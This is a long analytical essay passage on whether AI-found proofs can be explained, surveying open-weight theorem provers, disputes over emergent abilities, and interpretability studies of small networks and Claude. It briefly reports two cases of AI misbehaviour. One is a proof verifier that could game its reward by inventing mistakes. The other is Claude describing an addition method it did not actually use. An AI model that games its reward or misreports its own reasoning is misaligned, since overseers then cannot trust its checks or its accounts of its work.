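Some questions about a proof concern people more than the model, such as whether somebody suggested the method, how many attempts failed first, and which papers the agents read. Readers can answer these from a run record, but not from the weights or the training data. Premise 1 leaves out the run record, although the record would help more than the weights in deciding who deserves credit.

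A laboratory can also publish a run record while keeping its model secret. An and colleagues published part of such a record for *QED*. They ran the system on 18 research projects without human guidance, and it solved five. In one configuration, it generated 214 candidate proofs. Its own checking stage accepted 17, and the experts who had proposed the problems accepted all 17. The researchers did not give full details of all the failures, partly because mathematicians are still working on some of the problems.

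The record is most informative together with the weights. Suppose a company had published both for the T-shaped tiles, and the record showed the message in which an agent first proposed colouring the board like a chessboard. A researcher could give the model the text that preceded that message and measure how likely it was to propose the colouring. They could then delete an earlier remark, or switch off part of the network, and see whether the probability fell. They would not need to repeat the search, because the record already contains the text.

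### What open-weight models have proved

Open-weight models that prove theorems already exist, so we can check whether publishing them has led to explanations of their proofs. One, DeepSeekMath-V2, writes informal proofs and was released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in November 2025. The paper *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains the model's training in detail. The researchers first used proofs marked by mathematicians to train a verifier, a model that looks for mistakes in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. A second model checked that the reported mistakes were real, because the verifier could otherwise earn a high reward by inventing them. The researchers then rewarded the main model for writing proofs that the verifier scored highly and for judging its own work honestly.

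For hard problems, the model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It uses the criticisms from these checks to revise the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 checks. With this method, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

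Other open-weight models write formal proofs. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that the best systems routinely solve over 99% of miniF2F, an older set of competition problems, and that open-weight models are close behind. PutnamBench, a set of 672 Putnam problems in Lean, was harder for them. In the January 2026 rankings in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), the open-weight Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 47, while the leading system, Aleph Prover, solved 668.

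Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* describes a software company's test of the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash on the 2026 Olympiad. The model scored 30 out of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal, and the run cost 12 cents.

Open models remain behind on research problems. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. But Kimi K3 and two other full-size open models solved between 5.5% and 6.7% on average of the 82 open problems that Li and colleagues used, compared with 14.0% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures depend on AI judges, which disagreed considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol judged that the three open models had solved only 1.2% to 3.7%.

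Closed systems also have the best-known results. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of papers that made substantial use of AI, found 717 named open problems in them, of which 103 remained open and 93 were only partly solved. It credits ChatGPT with two of the oldest fully solved problems, one that Erdős posed in 1943 and another from 1964. Fully open models are even further behind, and none of the famous proofs of 2026 came from one.

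Although the weights of these models are public, nobody appears to have published an explanation of how they produced any particular proof. Shao and colleagues explain how they trained DeepSeekMath-V2 and how its search selects proofs, but not how the weights produce an idea for one. Cline published the traces of its test runs, but these show only what the models wrote, not what in the network made them write it.

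This supports premise 3, that nobody can yet translate weights into reasons, but only weakly, because the most capable of these models are a few months old and few people may have tried. The experiments are now cheap, at least for competition problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash costs 12 cents to run on six Olympiad problems, so a university group could run it on the same six a thousand times for $120, and then examine the weights with whatever interpretability tools it has.

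## What it means to say that mathematical ability emerges

Calling a language model's mathematical ability emergent can mean that nobody programmed it, that it appeared suddenly as models grew, or that no present theory explains or predicts it. Each of these can be true without the others. Premise 2 of the sceptical argument is that the ability comes out of training and that nobody has written it down in readable form. The first meaning is enough for this premise.

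The other meanings of "emergent" would weaken the argument. If it meant "appearing in sudden jumps", premise 2 would depend on an unsettled dispute about how to measure those jumps. If it meant "unexplained", premise 2 would repeat premise 3, that nobody can yet translate the weights into reasons, and so would give it no support.

### An ability nobody programmed

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) contrasts two ways of building an AI system. In the older, symbolic approach, a programmer writes rules, and anyone can trace how the program applies them step by step. In the neural approach, training adjusts a network's weights until it performs well. Havlík's example is a network that learns to recognise cats, even in pictures it was not trained on. The ability is spread across the weights, and people generally cannot rewrite it as logical rules. Havlík calls this "creation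 without understanding", but admits that the phrase exaggerates, because engineers built these networks on purpose.

The leading models' mathematical ability is clearly unprogrammed in this sense, but developers can train for an ability without programming it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, note that some researchers call an ability emergent only if the model was not explicitly trained to have it. The arithmetic of early models met that condition, since they were trained only to continue text, but the mathematical ability of 2026 models does not, because their developers reward them for correct mathematics. OpenAI, for example, set out to build a model that could prove theorems and succeeded without specifying how the model should do it.

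People had also written down much of the mathematics already. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that training on so much human language may have implicitly "programmed" the models, and that the more language already describes the world, the weaker claims of emergence become. Park points out that the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, for example, relied on class field towers, a piece of number theory that took about a century to develop. Books explain class field towers, but none contains a procedure for reaching them from a question about points in a plane. Premise 2 is therefore true of whatever procedure the model used, but not of much of the mathematics it drew on.

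### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the idea that abilities emerge suddenly. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. Plotted against model size, the score stays near chance over a wide range and then climbs steeply.

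Three-digit addition became a standard example. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) cite figures showing that a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Wei and colleagues also found that asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering, now standard practice in mathematics, helped only once models had about 100 billion weights.

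In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way researchers score answers can produce sudden jumps in measured ability. Suppose an answer has *L* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If only a perfect answer counts, the model's score is roughly *p*ᴸ. As models grow, *p* can rise smoothly while *p*ᴸ stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

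The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a proof. If each of 20 steps succeeds with probability 0.9, the whole proof succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If each succeeds with probability 0.99, the figure is about 82%.

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that a 20-step proof is right | Chance that a 200-step proof is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | Less than one in a billion |
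| 0.99 | 82% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 82% |

A model whose per-step accuracy rose steadily from 0.9 to 0.99 would seem to have suddenly learned to write 20-step proofs, but it would still fail at most 200-step ones. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. A model that detects its own mistakes, or tests each step with a proof checker, can do much better than the figures in the table.

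Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved gradually with model size. When they used more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced sudden jumps in the measured performance of image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

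Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six of their tasks, small models assigned steadily higher probability to the correct answers while still scoring near chance. But Wei and colleagues considered the explanation incomplete, partly because it did not let anyone predict when a jump would come. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were mirages, not that models cannot have them.

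All-or-nothing scoring is less arbitrary in mathematics than in most subjects, because a single false step can leave a theorem unproved. Models could therefore start solving famous problems in quick succession even while their underlying skill grew steadily. The burst of AI solutions that Pagel counted in 2026 is compatible with either a sudden or a gradual change inside the models.

### What later studies found

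Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think Schaeffer and colleagues had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

Some jumps in performance still appear when researchers change the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. Performance improved abruptly once the training loss, the average penalty for errors in predicting the next token, fell below a certain level. The improvement was abrupt even when the researchers scored the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which can change by any small amount. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the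 same time during training.

Size can also impose a real threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, the successive stages of its computation. That minimum rises with the difficulty of the task.

Berti and colleagues also doubt that counting wrong tokens is a good measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

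Berti and colleagues also describe contrary evidence from Sun and Wang, who analysed two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 open models. They found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks, which included school and competition mathematics. Earlier claims of such jumps had mostly relied on a few well-known models.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests how both sides could be right. According to Berti and colleagues, the researchers trained at least 200 small networks of each size on counting and addition, changing only the random seed. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the networks split into two clusters, those that had learned the task and those that had not, even when scored on a continuous scale. The share of successful networks rose smoothly with size. A researcher who trained one network of each size could therefore see a jump, while the average over many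 would change gradually.

A blanket claim that the jumps in mathematical ability are real, or that they are all mirages, is hard to defend. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds when the metric, the prompt and the selection of questions change, and if researchers can identify a mechanism behind the jump.

Premise 2 does not depend on how the dispute ends. If every curve turned out to be perfectly smooth, a method of proof would be no easier to read in the finished model's weights. Abrupt jumps would not establish the premise either. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only when it is complete. It fails every test until the programmer adds the final loop, but the programmer wrote every line and can explain why it then passes.

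### What theory can and cannot explain

Scientists outside AI have long used "emergence" in a sense that almost reverses the sceptic's point. In physics, as Krakauer and colleagues explain, a property is emergent if it allows a simpler description at a higher level, as when physicists explain water without tracking its molecules. The property need not appear suddenly. By this standard, calling mathematical ability emergent implies that a compact explanation of it exists. Krakauer and colleagues think researchers should find such a description inside a language model before calling its abilities emergent, and they consider the evidence so far incomplete.

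In a July 2026 essay, Park uses the word in the more common way. Park mainly argues for funding mathematics in the United States, partly because people are coming to rely on systems that nobody understands. Park calls the gap between the simple rule of predicting the next token and results such as the disproof of Erdős's conjecture "one of the central scientific facts of the present moment".

The important part of Park's argument is the lack of a theory, since a simple rule with complex results is not necessarily a mystery. Park says that there is no systematic mathematical theory of how large networks form internal concepts, why some abilities appear abruptly, or which forms of reasoning will emerge at a given scale. Mathematicians ask about an unfamiliar object's symmetries, its limiting behaviour and which examples are typical, but nobody can yet answer such questions about the inside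 of a leading model. Researchers have decoded a tiny network that does modular addition, but Park stresses that they succeeded only because they recognised the mathematics it had learned.

Researchers have made some progress in explaining why abilities emerge abruptly and predicting when they will. Gu and others, whose study Berti and colleagues describe, found that models suddenly start to memorise rare facts above a certain size, and derived a formula for that threshold. OpenAI reported that it could predict GPT-4's performance from models trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power, although some abilities remained unpredictable. Another method forecasts emergent abilities, but only within a fourfold range of scale.

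None of this would tell a mathematician how a model found a proof. If OpenAI had correctly forecast in August 2026 that its next model would solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the proof would have been less surprising, but how the model found it would have been just as unclear.

The most important gap for the sceptical argument is how networks form concepts, which even optimists agree is still an open question. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory, which they call "learning mechanics", is beginning to take shape. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, and simple laws that relate a model's error to its size. Theory also helps engineers tune the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, on a small model and transfer it to a large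 one. But Simon, Kunin and colleagues concede that no unified framework explains why or how neural networks perform so well, and they expect a theory of large language models to take considerable time.

Simon and colleagues say that the central challenge is "not opacity, but complexity", because researchers can record every weight and every training example. Their apparent disagreement with the sceptical argument is mostly about wording. They use "opacity" to mean hidden ingredients, which is closer to secrecy, and complexity is a good explanation for opacity in the sceptic's sense.

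Even a mature learning mechanics might not explain how a model found a proof. Simon and colleagues expect it to describe mainly aggregate quantities, as the physics of gases does, and to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own. It might predict that a model of a certain size will master proof by induction, but not explain why the model used induction at a particular point in a proof. They look to interpretability research for that kind of explanation.

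### Whether the valuable abilities are the unexplainable ones

Park describes what nobody understands at present. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the stronger claim that the truly valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that no complete set of human-readable rules could capture. If Cheng is right, a full explanation of these models is impossible, however good the tools become. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

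1. Suppose that people could fully explain a language model.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules would completely describe its behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. But expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the supposition.

Expert systems were the dominant kind of AI in the 1980s. Their developers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into if-then rules. The systems worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell," Cheng explains that they failed because the specialists could not put the most valuable part of their knowledge into words.

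The argument fails because "expert system" means different things in lines 3 and 4. In line 3 it covers every possible set of readable rules, including sets that nobody has thought of. The history behind line 4 concerns only the rules that people wrote. It shows that people could not write rules as good as a language model, but such rules may still exist.

A small network provides a counterexample to that inference. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a network with nine neurons in its hidden layers that classified records in a dataset on adults' incomes with 85.4% accuracy. A decision tree, which is a set of if-then rules learned directly from the data, was 84.3% accurate. The researchers also extracted a list of if-then rules from the network itself, and by design this list was exactly as accurate as the network. Someone reasoning as Cheng does from the decision tree's result might have wrongly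 concluded that if-then rules were too weak to match the network.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) uses a related method for networks that control machines. In a common type of network, each neuron adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Which neurons have positive totals determines a simple formula for the rest of the calculation. An equivalent decision tree can therefore check whether each neuron's total is positive, one neuron after another, and apply the right formula at the end.

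These rules may not help a reader, though. Nine neurons have at most 2⁹, or 512, on-off combinations, but a thousand have up to about 10³⁰¹. So the argument depends on what "human-readable" means. If it means only that a person can read each rule, the failure of expert systems gives no reason to think that a matching set is impossible. If it means that a person can grasp the whole set, Cheng may well be right that none exists for a large language model, but the proof does not establish it. The history is at best weak evidence, because the developers of expert systems depended on what specialists could say, while researchers who study a network's weights do not.

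Cheng argues that the obstacle to writing down the rules is structural, and not merely that there are too many of them. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on the force he has used, and so on. Language, logic and mathematical formulas are discrete, Cheng argues, so they cannot capture quantities that vary continuously and all depend on one another.

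Mathematics routinely describes continuous quantities. The velocity of a fluid at each point depends continuously on the pressure and velocity around it, and the Navier–Stokes equations express this dependence in a few lines. Solving the equations is much harder than writing them down, just as explaining a model is harder than publishing its weights, but the difficulty does not come from a mismatch between discrete symbols and continuous quantities.

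Cheng also argues that AI systems could not supply the missing explanation. According to Cheng, a model could not explain itself because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from fully describing itself. The theorem establishes that any consistent formal system of a certain kind, if it includes enough arithmetic, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. It does not rule out self-description, and Gödel's proof relies on using arithmetic to describe proofs in arithmetic. Cheng objects to using a larger model because someone would then have to explain the larger one. But a person could test its explanation against the smaller model's behaviour without knowing how the larger model produced it.

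Even a successful proof by contradiction would show only that the rules cannot explain some of a model's abilities, not that these are exactly the valuable ones. It would not rule out partial explanations either, because Cheng's definition of "fully explained" requires rules that are right about every possible input. Cheng cites a more modest theorem, that any explanation much simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. A simple explanation could still work for the case someone cares about. A mathematician who wonders why a model turned to class field towers wants an explanation of that decision, which need not also work for the model's poetry. Cheng accepts that local explanations are worth seeking, so even on Cheng's view, researchers might be able to explain how a model arrived at a particular proof.

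## What interpretability can recover from open weights

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that nobody can yet translate weights into reasons, is false for one small network. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what a network computes by examining its internal workings, have worked out how that network does a single kind of arithmetic. They can also explain parts of some short answers from a commercial language model, but explaining a research-level proof would be a far larger task.

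### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small language-model-style network to add modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 100 and 50 add up to 150, so the answer is 150 − 113 = 37.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. At first it only memorised the training sums. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%, so it had learned a general method. They then worked out that method from the weights.

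The network treats each number as a rotation. Picture a dial that turns 14/113 of a full circle, or about 44.6 degrees, for every step of 1. To add 100 and 50, the network does the following:

1. It looks up the angle for each number. After 100 steps the dial points to 140.2 degrees (ignoring full turns), and after 50 steps it points to 70.1 degrees. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, not the angle itself.
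2. It combines the two rotations with a formula from school trigonometry, cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and the matching formula for sines. The result is the sine and cosine of 210.3 degrees.
3. It scores every candidate answer *c* from 0 to 112 by the cosine of the angle between 210.3 degrees and the dial's position after *c* steps. After 37 steps the dial also points to 210.3 degrees, so the angle between them is zero and 37 gets a score of 1, the highest possible.

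A single dial gives other candidates almost the same score as the right answer, so the network uses five and adds up their scores. Each dial turns by *k*/113 of a full turn per step, where *k* is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. The total score for a candidate *c* is roughly the sum of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) over these five values of *k*. For the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so each angle is a whole number of turns and all five cosines equal 1.

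| Candidate for 100 + 50 | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |

On the first dial, 45 scores almost as well as 37, but the other dials rule it out. (The real network does not give the five dials exactly equal weight, which the table ignores.)

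Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. They also replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons in its main layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines. The network's already tiny loss rose by 3%, and its accuracy did not change. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible story about the weights, because the network still works when the formulas replace the neurons they describe.

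The explanation also showed why the network's accuracy had jumped. The rotation method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

This success was possible because the network was tiny and the researchers could run it on every possible input, which nobody can do with a model that reads text. The network had one layer and, by a count from its published dimensions, roughly 225,000 weights. Kimi K3, the largest open model, has about 12 million times as many.

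Park stresses that they also recognised the structure as Fourier analysis, which breaks a repeating pattern into frequencies. Once researchers know a structure, they can look for it elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in a different kind of network, which learned to do the sums with images.

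Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network that performed one task with one circuit, meaning a group of connected parts that carries out a task. They warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and bigger circuits.

### Tracing one answer in a commercial model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) tries to explain individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Decoding the whole model was not feasible, so the researchers investigated what led it to produce a particular token.

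The researchers started by training a replacement for the model's neurons, many of which seemed to respond to unrelated things. The replacement has 30 million "features". Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas or rhyming. For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features were active and how strongly each one raised or lowered the others and the final output. They removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

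Such a graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers strengthened or suppressed features inside Claude itself. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude continues with "Austin". The graph had features for Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

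For the sum 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel:

- **A path for the approximate size.** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a total near 92.
- **A path for the last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a total ending in 5.

Claude answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked how it had got there, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but the graph for the longer conversation showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition by a separate process. A mathematician therefore can't find out how a model reached a result by asking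 it.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic. Claude used it to fill in the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two 9s, the year became 1998. They could not explain how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition. For a proof, the most interesting thing to explain would be why the model chose its approach. With Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, for example, people want to know why the model turned to number theory.

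Another example is closer to what a proof requires. To complete the expression (4 + 5) * 3, Claude has to use 9 as an intermediate result, much as a proof uses a lemma. The features for 4 + 5 pushed Claude towards writing "9", but in this context they also fed the 9 into the multiplication, and Claude wrote 27.

The other example concerns planning. Claude had to add a second line to a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. It ended the line with "rabbit", and when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found planned words like these in about half the poems they examined.

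A model may use a lemma a hundred pages after writing it. To do so, it relies on attention, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The tracing method takes the original model's attention pattern as given and does not explain it. Lindsey and colleagues point out that this omission hid a crucial step even when Claude was giving the opposite of "small".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. When the method worked, the overall picture was usually clear after one or two hours, but checking it could take longer.

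Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outsiders draw these graphs for open-weight models, with examples from Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, has since added Gemma 3, and the software is no longer limited to a fixed list of models. A mathematics department could trace a step of a proof written by one of these models, but not one written by Claude, whose weights are private.

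### What individual neurons do

Researchers used replacement models mainly because of a theory called superposition. It holds that a network that needs more concepts than it has neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron, so reading the neurons directly is hopeless. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for this theory, some of which Cammarata had helped to collect.

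The best-known example was a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cats and cars. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Other neurons look incoherent because they branched out during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

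In an essay, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons, using a different model and cruder tools. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and admits that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

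In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) found that descriptions in terms of neurons can be as sparse as those in terms of learned features. They traced circuits directly on the neurons, which would remove the need for a replacement model and the errors it introduces.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, give the technical evidence for Goodfire's position. They used AI agents to write a short description of what each neuron does. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. That is a fairly easy test, because random text rarely resembles whatever the neuron detects. The agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly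 than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, and promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

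Critics doubt that this amounts to understanding a model. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University describes Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal processes. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% need not conflict, since someone could know what nearly every neuron responds to and still not know how the neurons work together to produce a proof.

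The number of neurons involved is a large part of the problem. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they tested at each step, and the model's average prediction penalty rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai noted that this result came from a single model and repeated the test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has many more neurons.

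In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the remaining 7.8% comes to 320 active neurons per layer for each token. A proof of 10,000 tokens would therefore produce 3.2 million activations in a single layer. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, someone would still have to find the explanation in a list of millions of readable entries.

Another approach picks out only the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces a technique for this, the J-lens, and reports that models use these concepts for flexible reasoning. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version, with public code and a demonstration on the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B.

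With such a tool, a researcher could check whether the concept of a class field tower was active in a model before the model first wrote the words. That would help show when the idea arose, but it might not explain where it came from. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model can put some of its concepts into words, but that far more of its processing is automatic.

### From one answer to a run by thousands of agents

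Rough arithmetic shows how far these methods are from explaining the Navier–Stokes proof. An attribution graph explains one token. Suppose that tracing always worked and took two hours per token. At about 1,000 tokens per page, explaining every token on one page of the written proof would take 2,000 hours, or one working year. If one in a thousand of the agents' 2.7 million messages contained an important decision, and explaining one token in each of those were enough, the messages would take another 5,400 hours, or 2.7 working years.

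| What a researcher wants to explain | Graphs needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One answer to 36 + 59 | 1 | 2 hours |
| One token in each important message | 2,700 | About 3 working years |
| Every token of the 166-page proof | 166,000 | About 170 working years |
| Every token the agents wrote | 130 billion | About 130 million working years |

Nobody needs the last row, since most tokens in a proof are routine. The second row is a better target, and a small team could do that much work. But the method works less well than all these figures imply. Lindsey and colleagues used short prompts and a small model, and still failed to get a satisfying account for about three-quarters of the prompts. Anthropic gives a similar figure of a few hours for prompts of tens of words, and says that both the method and the ways of making sense of its results must improve before it can handle thousands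 of words. An agent in the middle of a research problem may have far more text than that in its context.

AI agents could do much of the work, as they did when Tigges and colleagues had them describe neurons. If 10,000 agents could each draw a graph in two hours, they would cover the whole 166-page proof in about 33 hours, but they would produce 166,000 graphs, more than anyone could take in. A useful explanation would have to leave out nearly all of them, and choosing which to keep requires some idea of where the important decisions were.

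The weights would not help with that choice. To find the important messages, researchers would need the run record and every version of the model that OpenAI used during the run. Some of the explanation would be outside the model. One group of agents pursued a breakdown while another looked for smoothness because they received different instructions, which anyone could read if OpenAI published them.

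### Why open weights are necessary but not enough

All the neuron studies from Goodfire and Anthropic's fellows used at least some models that anyone can download. So when inneratom-ai doubted that a result from one model would hold generally, the result could be tested on 23 others within weeks. Nobody outside the companies can do this for the models behind the famous proofs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026), another pseudonymous writer, praises Goodfire's work but regrets that outsiders don't know whether the techniques apply to companies' models with secret designs.

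Outsiders also have different priorities from Anthropic. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the company's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour and tracing its causes. This is a reasonable choice for a company whose models have caused security incidents, but finding out how Claude arrived at the Riemann hypothesis does not fit these priorities very well. Mathematicians who want to know may have to investigate it themselves, which would require the weights.

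Having the weights does not guarantee an explanation. Anthropic had a large research team, tools built for the purpose and complete access to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but got satisfying insight into only a quarter of short prompts. Experts can also misread a network they are free to study. If Cammarata is right, some leading researchers in the field misunderstood a published image-recognition network for about seven years.

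Premise 3 therefore needs narrower wording. Researchers can translate some weights into reasons, completely for modular addition and partially for a short sum or a rhyme. They cannot yet do this for a research-level proof, which is the case the sceptical argument is about.

### Whether the obstacle is permanent

Better tools and more labour could reduce the part of the obstacle that comes from scale. A more fundamental worry is that a model might rely on concepts that people do not have. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) calls a distinction a xeno-representation if a model uses it and no human concept adequately captures it. The term does not cover ideas that people have overlooked but would understand once they saw them.

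If a model's internal state could vary continuously, some ways of dividing its possible states into two groups would have no finite description. We can list all finite descriptions one after another, starting with the shortest, so there are only as many descriptions as there are whole numbers. The ways of dividing the states would form a larger infinity.

The argument is valid for the idealised model it describes, but it does little to show that real models are incomprehensible. Because computers round numbers, a real model has a finite number of possible states. Anyone could in principle describe any property of those states by listing the ones that have it, although the list would be far too long to use. Even if indescribable properties existed, training may never lead a model to use one. Pierucci and colleagues leave that question to experiments.

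Researchers could learn something about a concept in a model even if nobody could name it. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Suppose a certain pattern of activity appeared whenever a model was about to turn a geometry problem into number theory, and the model stuck to geometry whenever researchers suppressed the pattern. They would have a real explanation, but a frustrating one for a mathematician, because they would know where the change of method came from and how to prevent it, but not what the pattern meant.

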